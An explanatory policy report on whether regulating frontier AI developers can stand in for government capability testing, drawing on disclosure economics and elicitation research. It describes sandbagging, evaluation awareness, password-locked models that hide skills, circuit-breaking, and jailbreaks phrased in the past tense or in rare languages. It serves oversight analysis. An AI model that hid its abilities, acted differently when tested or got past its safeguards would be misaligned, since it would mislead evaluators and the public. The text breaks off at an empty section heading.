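# Whether regulating AI companies can substitute for government understanding of what their most capable models can do

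## What is being asked, and the terms needed to follow it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. A single model may write software, answer graduate-level chemistry questions and search computer systems for security flaws. Some of these abilities could help people cause serious harm. Governments deal with that risk by placing duties on the companies, such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, and by employing their own staff to test the models. Officials and researchers disagree about whether a government with thorough rules for companies still needs its own testers.

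California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, takes a mixed approach. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain powers to check their claims (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). In August 2026, the White House settled on a federal framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which companies join voluntarily (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

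### How a frontier model comes by its capabilities

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of connected processing units that picks up its skills from examples. Programmers write ordinary software as a list of instructions, so they have at least a specification to check it against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of building a model. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts a missing piece of that data, such as the next word of a sentence, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections to reduce the error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

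The next stage is post-training, in which developers train the network further on chosen examples and reward it for outputs that people prefer and for correct answers in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them. They usually alternate between this training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Then they connect the model to other software, which may let it search the web, run code or plan a task over many steps.

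Developers train a model to make correct predictions or earn high rewards, and it develops skills that help it do so. No one specifies in advance that it should be able to, for example, find a flaw in a web browser. Developers can forecast some of the outcome. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model's average error on its training task tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). It also reports that particular abilities, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, can improve much more suddenly. Researchers dispute how much of this suddenness is real, but developers still cannot reliably predict from a smooth fall in average error which tasks the next model will manage.

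Inspecting the finished network does not settle what a model can do either. What the model has learned is spread across billions or trillions of parameters, and the methods for interpreting them rely on large simplifications and can mislead. That leaves testing, which is always incomplete because nobody can list every task a general-purpose model might be good at. Some capabilities are discovered only after the public starts using the model. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people before learning some of what it can do.

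### Capability, evaluation and safeguard

For public safety purposes, a capability is what a model can do when someone prompts it well, equips it properly and gives it enough attempts, whether or not anyone has seen it do so yet. An evaluation is a test that measures a capability or a safeguard. Its result applies only to the conditions of the test, and a determined user may get more out of the model by arranging better ones.

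Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Some methods are very simple. Researchers found that models solved more problems when a prompt told them to think step by step. Testers can also supply a calculator or a search engine, train the model further on material from the field in question, or let it try more often. The elicitation gap is the difference that remains between the evaluation's result and the model's real ability. Because of this gap, success in a test is stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a practice network can break into that network, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested with too little effort. Failure can also result from sandbagging, which is scoring below real ability because of something the model or its developer does, or from evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that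 it is being tested.

Results also go out of date, because developers and customers keep training released models on new data and connecting them to better tools. With these changes, a model may do things in the autumn that it could not do in the spring.

A safeguard is a measure that stops users from reaching a dangerous capability. Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, and train models to refuse certain requests. Most safeguards leave the capability in place, although removing dangerous material from the training data can prevent some of it from forming. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. Researchers have jailbroken models by putting a harmful request in the past tense or in a language that was rare in the training data. An evaluation of a model that refuses may therefore reveal something about its safeguards but very little about its capabilities.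 This distinction matters in practice for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because users can train the refusals away and the developer cannot recall the model.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell, and that outsiders know little about these internal systems. A duty that begins at public release does not cover this use.

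### Regulating a company and understanding its models

Regulating an AI company means giving it legal duties, requiring it to disclose information and penalising breaches. A government that wants to understand the company's models needs access to them, staff who can design tests and interpret the results, and tests it has run itself.

Information duties are close to the border between regulating AI companies and understanding their models. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) divides them into transparency requirements, which make a company publish information, and reporting requirements, which make it send information to an agency in confidence. Reporting can cover more sensitive matters without exposing trade secrets, while publication lets academics and civil society help interpret the information. Both are forms of self-reporting, meaning regulation in which the authority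 gets its information from the company it regulates. The company chooses or runs most of the tests, and officials read its account of them.

Such information can fall short because the company withholds it or because the company lacks it. Penalties and whistleblower protections address concealment, but they do much less about ignorance, because a company cannot disclose what it does not know. A law can require a company to learn more by running certain tests before release, but someone then has to decide which tests are hard enough. Toner and Fist, writing in 2023 after a series of workshops on frontier AI rules, thought it premature to fix a set of tests in law. They proposed that developers first report the assessments they already run, and that government build its own expertise in the meantime, so that developers would not be "grading their own homework".

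Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 differ on whether the government would test AI models itself. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave testing to independent verification organisations, which are separate from both the developer and the government. A government could therefore regulate AI companies strictly and still learn only secondhand what their models can do.

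Three public bodies come up often in this debate. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of Britain's science and technology department, studies the capabilities of advanced models and tests ways of reducing their risks. The European AI Office is a regulator, and companies send it some of their safety documents under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act.

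### Five decisions a government faces

Whether one source of information can substitute for another depends on what officials need the information for. Duties placed on companies would be a full substitute if officials relying on company information alone could decide as well, and as early, as officials with their own tests. This report applies that standard to five decisions.

1. Where to set a threshold. Rules for frontier models need a line between the models they cover and the rest, and legislators have usually drawn it by training cost or computing power. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Toner and Fist add that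 companies might account for computing power creatively to stay under a limit, much as people split bank transfers to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule. Drawing the line by danger would avoid both troubles, but it requires knowing which models have which capabilities.

2. Whether to believe a report. A company may state that its model gives a novice no real help with a biological weapon. An official has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough and whether the model has changed since. Honest reports can also be inconclusive: in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices such help.

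3. Whether to delay a release. Officials must first know that there is something to delay. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, contains the warning that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. The remedy it proposes is mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, which is company information. Once officials do know, they have to weigh the danger against the cost of holding back a useful product, often in a short time.

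4. Which defences to prepare. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines would blunt a biological attack, while patching software and keeping offline backups would blunt a digital one. These measures cost money and take time, so officials need to know which capability is coming, and roughly when, before it is in general use.

5. How to judge where rivals stand. A duty on American companies yields no reports from a Chinese laboratory. Governments can test foreign models once they are available, as both CAISI and UK AISI have done with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They can also ask domestic companies for their estimates, though those companies have a commercial interest in how strong their competitors appear.

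### The positions

The argument includes three claims, each of which could be true without the others. First, developers may not know what their models can do. Second, companies that report on themselves may leave out things they know. Third, restraint, meaning any rule or choice that delays or limits the development or release of models, could give rival states the lead.

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made an early case for governments to build their own capacity to assess AI. At the time, governments learned about AI mainly by occasionally convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow. They wanted governments to measure AI systems and research continuously and to do the core of the work in-house, so that the results would suit policy needs, public servants would learn to understand the technology, and governments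 would depend less on outside parties. They predicted that without such monitoring, deployments would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They based their proposal on a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. The study is good evidence that a public laboratory can discover what vendors have not advertised, but facial recognition is a single task with an agreed measure of success, and there is no agreed list of such tasks for frontier models. Whittlestone and Clark also wanted governments to test only what an ordinary customer could buy, with no privileged access to company information, so their scheme would miss internal deployment.

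Anderljung and colleagues started from the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", which is that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and escape notice, both during development and after release. A developer that does not know of a danger cannot design a safeguard against it, and by the time anyone notices, others may have copied or stolen the model. The paper, whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough. It largely proposed duties: safety standards, registration and reporting, risk assessments before release, and scrutiny by outside experts, with a supervisory authority or licences to enforce them. The premise that developers may be ignorant supports making companies test more, but it does not by itself justify government testing, because a public tester faces the same opaque network and the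 same endless list of tasks. The case for public testing also requires that government staff would look in different places, know things that companies do not (about nuclear weapons, say), or have less reason to stop looking.

Winter and Bullock also hold that a model may have capabilities its makers don't at first know about, and they call for both duties on companies and capacity within government. They would have governments avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate well, through reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government evaluations and, above all, hiring, because expertise takes years to build. They take seriously the objection that officials given new powers will look for reasons to use them. In response, they propose oversight by elected politicians and favor powers to gather information over powers to command.

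Hardly anyone argues that a company's word is enough, but the closest position is that duties on companies, backed by private checking, are enough. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that AI governance should rely on private mechanisms at least as much as on law, and the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills give the checking to independent organisations. Winter and Bullock reply that the leading proposals of this kind still assume a highly competent public office to license the private checkers and dismiss the bad ones. If they are right, a government that uses private checking needs less expertise of its own, but still needs some.

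Others fear that either course will slow their country down. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, wants government only to enforce existing law and encourage voluntary standards, and Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness urged the EU to concentrate on closing its innovation gap with the United States and China. In December 2026, the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, arguing that acting alone could restrict British access to technology developed abroad, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The strength of such objections depends on the measure. Winter and Bullock calculate that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. A power to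 hold back a finished model would burden a company far more.

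## Economic models of companies that report on themselves

Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled how companies that report on themselves may hide information or lack it, usually using a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does. An AI developer reporting to a government is in a similar position, but it reports on the danger of an AI model rather than the quality of a product. Economists can use these models to work out what a company would do in its own interest under given rules, but not how candid or well informed a real developer is. What the company would do depends heavily on what the government can find out for itself.

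### Unravelling

The result most favourable to self-reporting is called unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The buyer cannot see inside a box but knows that the seller has counted the apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even as a monopolist who will never see the buyer again. On this reasoning, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying.

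The same argument applies to danger. Let x be the danger of an AI model, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose the company knows x and wants officials to think it is low. If officials assume a silent company's model has the average danger, 0.5, every company with a danger below 0.5 gains by reporting. Only companies between 0.5 and 1 then stay silent, so officials raise their estimate to 0.75. Companies between 0.5 and 0.75 now gain by reporting too, which raises the estimate to 0.875, and so on. In general, if only companies above some level t stay silent, officials expect a silent company's danger to be (1 + t)/2. This is greater than t whenever t is below 1, so a company at t looks safer if it reports. The process stops only at t = 1, when officials know how dangerous every company's model is.

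Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for what he called persuasion games, and gave a regulated firm facing a regulator as an example. He stated that the result requires the recipient of a report to be able to check both the facts in it and the statement "I have reported everything I know", and to assume the worst about anything missing.

Reports on AI models meet these conditions poorly. Grossman limited his argument to claims that are easy to communicate and check, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasted these with claims about a doctor's expertise. Explaining a contribution to ulcer research might take four years of medical training, while "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is quick to say but hard to verify. A developer's assurance that its model gives novices no real help with a weapon is also quick to give and hard to verify, and only a specialist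 can interpret the test records behind it.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the data. The seller then reports the most favourable items, up to the buyer's limit. The buyer can infer that the rest are no better than the worst item reported, but not how much worse they are. If a developer has run 40 evaluations and a government office can properly digest ten, the office will see the ten most reassuring. An office with more expert staff therefore learns more from the same reporting duty. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar view on practical grounds. It proposes that developers report training plans, test results and incidents to government, and lists technical competence among the things the receiving agencies need, a capacity it says governments will have to develop.

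Unravelling also weakens when reporting is costly, for instance because a report exposes trade secrets. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the standard treatment, in which each disclosure carries a cost c. In the example above, a company would then report only if x + c were below (1 + t)/2, which gives a silence threshold of 1 − 2c. With a cost of 0.1, companies would withhold the most dangerous fifth of results. Confidential reporting lowers that cost, so companies would withhold fewer results.

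### When the company may not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. In his model, as Smith presents it, a manager may have no information, and a manager who has none cannot credibly prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is withholding news or has none.

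To see how much they can hide, let p be the probability that the company knows the danger of its model. Officials know p but cannot tell an informed company from an ignorant one. The company reports any danger below t and stays silent above it. Silent companies are then of two kinds. A fraction 1 − p of all companies know nothing, and their models have an average danger of 1/2. A further fraction p(1 − t) know that the danger is above t, and theirs average (1 + t)/2. An official who meets silence should expect the weighted average:

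E = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p(1 − t)] = (1 − pt²) ÷ 2(1 − pt)

A company exactly at t must be indifferent between speaking, which reveals t, and silence, which leads officials to believe E. Setting E equal to t gives pt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

t = (1 − √(1 − p)) ÷ p

| Chance that the company knows (p) | It stays silent above (t) | Share of companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that know |
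|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 10% | 90% |

In the model, companies hide only their most dangerous results, and they can hide many of them if there is even a small chance that a silent company is ignorant. Even when 99% of companies know what they have built, the most dangerous 9% of results never reach the government. Officials also overestimate the danger from silent companies that are ignorant and underestimate it from those that are hiding results. When half of companies know what they have built (p = 0.5), officials rate every silent company at 0.59, although the ignorant ones average 0.5 and the ones hiding results average 0.79. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes informed firms in this position as riding on the coattails of those that do not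 know.

Being more suspicious of silence does not solve the problem. Whatever pattern of withholding an official assumes, t is the highest expected danger that silence could justify inferring. Smith notes the equivalent result for company value. Suppose an official may delay a release only when the expected danger exceeds 0.7. At p = 0.5, t is about 0.586, so silence alone could never justify a delay. Raising the stakes does not change the share of results that companies hide. If danger ran from 0 to 1,000, t would be 586 and the share would be the same.

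What does help is learning whether the company knows. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye studied investors who sometimes discover that a firm has received information, and found that firms withhold less as this becomes more likely. The effect is easy to add to the example. Suppose that in half of all cases an inspector finds out whether a silent company has test results, without seeing the results themselves. A silent company that turns out to be informed is then rated at (1 + t)/2, and the threshold solves

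t = 1/2 × (1 + t)/2 + 1/2 × (1 − pt²) ÷ 2(1 − pt)

At p = 0.5, this raises t from 0.59 to 0.72, so companies hide about a third fewer results. An authority with powers of inspection can get this benefit without testing any AI models itself.

The value of p for real developers is an empirical question. Kolt and colleagues assume that developers have "significant access" to safety information, which suggests a high p, but they also call the capabilities of frontier systems often unpredictable. Because of the elicitation gap, a company with a reassuring test result may still be uninformed for the purposes of the formula, and an inspector who sees that it has test results would wrongly count it as informed.

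These models also predict more secrecy than there is. Smith cites research on earnings forecasts which found that voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often managers release bad news. Managers may want a reputation for frankness or fear being sued for withholding bad news. AI developers may have similar reasons for admissions like those they made in 2025 about biological weapons. The models are therefore better evidence of which results a company is tempted to hide than of how often it hides them.

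These models also assume that a company wants only to look safe. An AI developer also wants customers and investors to see its product as powerful, and the same skill can be both valuable and dangerous. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news pleases investors but may also provoke someone else to act in a way that hurts the firm. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only middling results. An AI developer in that position would advertise a model that is good at finding software flaws but keep quiet about one so good that officials might step in.

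### The incentive not to test

So far p has been fixed, but companies choose how much to learn, and a duty to disclose can affect that choice. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will test and disclose the results unless disclosure is mandatory, in which case it may choose not to test.

To see why, take p = 0.5 in the danger example and suppose the company cares only about how dangerous its model looks on average. Under voluntary disclosure, a company that does not test has to stay silent, and officials rate its model at 0.59. A company that tests can report any result below 0.59 and hide the rest, which lowers its average rating to 0.41, so testing is clearly worthwhile. If tests are free, every company will want to run them, p will rise to 1 and unravelling will bring out all the results. Now suppose the law requires companies to disclose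 whatever they know, and they obey. Officials can then infer that a silent company has not tested, so they rate its model at 0.5. A company that tests also gets 0.5 on average, because it must publish bad results along with good ones. It therefore gains nothing by testing, and any small cost or inconvenience will deter it.

Economists disagree about whether firms should have to disclose what they learn about their products. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers acquire more information than is socially desirable when disclosure is voluntary, and that they should be required to disclose. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies that conclusion, because mandatory disclosure no longer produces the ideal outcome if owners know more than buyers even before investigating. Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary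 disclosure can be better. In their model, a firm under mandatory disclosure still gains from testing because it can adjust its price to the result, but it gains less than if it could stay silent. When demand is linear, the firm's gain from testing under mandatory disclosure is exactly half of society's gain.

The economic argument for voluntary disclosure is a weak guide for a government worried about catastrophic misuse. According to the argument, firms test more, find more good news and publish it, so consumers buy more of the safe products. But firms keep the bad news from the extra tests hidden. Since the government most needs to hear about the worst models, it would gain from the extra testing only if companies quietly fixed the problems they found.

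A company has a stronger incentive not to test when a discovery would oblige it to act. Suppose a new AI model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability, and a free test would show whether it does. If the company tests and finds the capability, it must report it and install safeguards at a cost of 100. If it doesn't test, it faces a liability of 50 if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. Testing costs the company 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average and not testing costs 0.2 × 50 = 10, so it declines the test even though the test is free. Harm to the public affects the decision only through the liability.

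Now let a regulator test the model with probability q. If the regulator finds a dangerous capability that the company has not reported, the company pays for the safeguards and a penalty of 200. A company that did not test then expects to pay 0.2 × 300 = 60 if the regulator tests and 10 if it does not. Testing becomes the cheaper course when

10(1 − q) + 60q > 20

which means when q is above 0.2. In general, let d be the chance of a dangerous capability, M the cost of safeguards, L the expected liability and F the penalty. If dM is greater than L, the company tests when

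q > (dM − L) ÷ (dM − L + dF)

The figures are invented, but the formula implies that a larger penalty can make up for less frequent testing. With F = 1,000, the regulator needs to test only about 5% of models. But if there is no chance of discovery, no penalty is large enough. If the law punishes only companies that knew of a capability and failed to report it, a company that hasn't tested its model risks no penalty, so F is effectively zero. Even a regulator that tested every model would then give the company no reason to test first. The penalty gives companies a reason to test only if it also covers capabilities that they should have found.

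The quality of the regulator's own tests matters as much as their frequency. If the tests find only half of the dangerous capabilities, the regulator has to test 40% of models instead of 20%. If they find fewer than a fifth, even testing every model is not enough at the original penalty. A government with weak testers therefore loses much of the deterrent effect of its rules as well as the information from its tests.

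The same threshold applies to hiding results. A company whose tests found a dangerous capability pays 100 if it complies. If it hides the result, it expects to pay 50(1 − q) + 300q, which is more than 100 when q exceeds 0.2. Government testing therefore discourages companies from remaining ignorant as well as from hiding what they find, whereas whistleblower protection mainly discourages hiding.

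Raising the expected liability in the example from 10 to more than 20 would also make the company test, with no regulator involved. Polinsky and Shavell found that firms have a reason to learn about risks under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for any harm regardless of how careful it was. They also found that it then no longer matters whether disclosure is mandatory. These results hold only if the firm can compensate everyone in full, which no company could do after a large enough disaster. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that a seller may disclose less often when the damages for withholding go up or when detection becomes more likely. A likely reason is that the damages go to buyers, who will pay a silent seller more if they expect compensation later. Fines paid to the state would not have that side effect.

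### Requiring the tests

One reply is that the law can order companies to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept this in principle. They argue that if the government could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information, it should also require disclosure, because disclosure could no longer discourage testing. In Dye's model, compulsory testing also means that a silent company can no longer be assumed to have no results to disclose. When everyone knows that a company has run the tests, p is close to 1 and unravelling can begin.

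Someone then has to judge the tests. A frontier model would be much harder to cover than a simple product, and Polinsky and Shavell point out that regulators' imperfect knowledge limits their control even over simple products. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame of a certain intensity for 30 minutes, but not longer, and need not test whether the smoke is toxic.

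A company that is required to test has a reason to prefer a weak test. Suppose that in the example it can choose a test that finds a dangerous capability with probability s when one is present. If the regulator does no testing, the company expects to spend 20s on safeguards and 10(1 − s) on liability, or 10 + 10s in total. That total is 20 with a test that always finds the capability and 12.50 with one that finds it a quarter of the time. The company will therefore choose the weakest test that the rule allows. *Test Design* finds, in the related case of certification, that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the information they provide, and that a social planner could do better by raising the standard. The planner has to know what a good test looks like to raise the standard sensibly.

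A government can find out whether a company ran a test by demanding documents and taking testimony under oath, but it needs people who can evaluate AI models to determine whether the test was strong enough.

### When self-reporting saves enforcement effort

Self-reporting can still be useful to a regulator. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identified two advantages in areas such as environmental and safety regulation. The regulator saves resources because it does not have to detect people who come forward, and those people bear less risk because they face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

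Suppose there are 100 chemical spills a year, and the authority can trace 20 of them and fines each polluter it catches 200. A polluter then expects to pay 0.2 × 200 = 40. If the authority offers a fine of 39 to anyone who reports a spill, every polluter does better by reporting. The authority collects 3,900 instead of 4,000 but saves the cost of tracing 20 spills. It must still be able to trace a fifth of any spills that go unreported. If polluters came to believe it could trace only a tenth, they would expect to pay 20 for staying silent, so they would no longer report for a fine of 39.

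The savings also depend on polluters knowing that they have spilled something. A discount for honesty may well persuade an AI developer to report a capability it has found, but it gives the developer no reason to look for others. Kolt and colleagues suggest a different reward, in which developers receive other developers' safety information only if they contribute their own. This gives companies a reason to take part, but unless someone checked the quality of contributions, a company could qualify by submitting the results of a few easy tests.

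A dangerous capability can also be harder to detect than a spill, which usually leaves dead fish or a bad smell, so the authority knows there is a polluter to find. The capability may leave no trace until someone uses it, so a regulator that wants to maintain a one-in-five chance of discovery has to examine AI models that appear harmless.

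## Experiments on whether tests find what a model can do

When a regulator tests an apparently harmless AI model, the model will often fail a dangerous task, and the regulator must then decide how much the failure proves about what the model can do. Researchers have studied this question experimentally, for instance by hiding a known skill in a model and seeing whether other people could find it. The results are relevant to both company and government testers.

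### How much a failure proves

An evaluation gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, because a better-equipped user may succeed where testers failed. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, regardless of the results of other attempts. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Testers who made 20 attempts would discover the ability only 18% of the time, while users who made 1,000 attempts between them would discover it more than 99.9% of the time.

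Testers can also use a run of failures to put an upper limit on a model's success rate. If the true success rate is r, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, testers can rule out any r that would make such a run less than 5% likely. After 300 failures in a row, they can rule out rates above about 1%. A criminal with a 1% success rate and time for 1,000 tries would still succeed about ten times on average.

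| Attempts | Chance of seeing an ability that works 1% of the time | Highest success rate still possible if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

For most results in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers ran each task ten times per model. The report's averages over many tasks are much more reliable than the first row of the table, but ten failures on one task rule out very little. UK AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do at their best.

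The table also shows a best case. Attempts with the same prompt and tools tend to fail for the same reason, so 300 of them may provide far less information than 300 independent attempts. If the model would succeed with a prompt that nobody tried, repeating the old prompt will not reveal that.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions testers must make to turn a lower bound on a model's abilities into an upper bound. Testers must have thought of every way the model could do serious harm. They cannot ask it to carry out a real attack, so they set substitute tasks, and they must be right that a model that fails the substitute would also fail the real thing. They must also have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think testers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because testers can have advantages that attackers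 lack. Testers can work on a version of the model without refusal training, and train it further, while the public gets only a monitored service. (With an open-weight model, attackers can do all of this too.) For a model that might cause harm by acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify the assumption that testers have drawn out its full ability.

They propose a law requiring developers to publish and defend their assumptions, and to stop development if the defence is inadequate. They also think many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so their rule could halt much of frontier development. An official can accept their account of what remains uncertain after a failed test without accepting that remedy.

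### What cheap improvements add

Full elicitation is hard to achieve because a finished model is easy to improve. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published results on techniques such as better prompts, added tools and light further training. To compare gains on different tests, it converts each one into a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with computing power C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without the technique would have to be trained with computing power C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

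Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Encouraging a model to reason step by step required no training and was worth more than a ninefold increase on many tests. Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools took about 0.1% of the original training compute and was worth more than a twentyfold increase on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and put little confidence in any single figure. Most of the gains were limited to particular kinds of task.

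Even so, the figures pose a problem for rules that identify dangerous models by training compute. On a task where the gain is 5, a model trained with a fifth of the legal threshold could match an unimproved model at the threshold. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at a capability level below the one considered dangerous.

Developers have since built some of these techniques into their models, especially step-by-step reasoning, but outsiders can still make a released model more capable. UK AISI compared models in a minimal set-up with models in the best scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools and break its work into parts. In late 2024, the best scaffold raised the average success rate on a software engineering test by almost 40%. The difference has since shrunk, and UK AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful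 or the test had become too easy.

The larger gap now comes from how long testers let a model work. UK AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks, one of 32 steps on a corporate network and one of seven steps on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off at the highest budgets tried. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement.

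Later UK AISI tests with large computing budgets covered software engineering, mathematics and healthcare as well as hacking. They showed that tests with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what models can do, especially newer ones. More computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model levelled off within the standard budget. Tests with low budgets are therefore likely to miss more of a model's hacking ability than of its medical knowledge. An office that kept its test budget constant would understate each new generation of models by more than the last.

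### Skills hidden on purpose

Nobody knows the full ability of an ordinary model, so nobody can measure what share of it a test has found. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training models to hide known skills. The models performed well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the skills without the password. Most of the experiments used models with about seven billion parameters, small even for 2024, on programming problems, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions.

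Further training worked very well. On tasks with long answers, training on one good worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer carries little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had locked each subject with a different password.

The method worked less well when the examples were poor answers from a weaker model. The locked models then often stayed far below their real ability, however many answers they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakened an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic trained the model on answers from an earlier version of Claude. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. This usually recovered programming skill, but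 it did badly in mathematics when the locked model was initially so weak that it almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

Good examples will be hardest to find where a model is more capable than the people testing it. Greenblatt and colleagues also did not study developers who deliberately hide a skill from auditors. Such developers might make a model resistant to further training.

The "Elicitation Game", a 2025 paper by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several methods for recovering skills that had been hidden in models behind a password. Some of the models were also protected by circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and further training could both recover hidden skills, but only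 further training worked for writing code, and steering (adjusting a model's internal signals while it runs) failed.

Le and colleagues revisited the failure of steering by setting an internal signal to the value it has when the model answers honestly, instead of nudging it in some direction. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as further training did. It also worked on two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but it recovered only 44% on a third and failed on circuit-broken models.

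The method needs examples of the model answering honestly. For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues got these by using the password, which a real tester would not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) makes the same point about testing in general, and describes a way to build the comparison without a password, by writing the start of the model's answer.

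These results support the optimistic view that testers will often find a skill a model has if they can train the model on a few good examples. Developers are best placed to do this training because they hold the parameters and the training software. The main reservation is that researchers hid these skills behind a simple switch, and a skill that nobody deliberately hid may be harder to bring out.

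### Whether testers can recognise sandbagging

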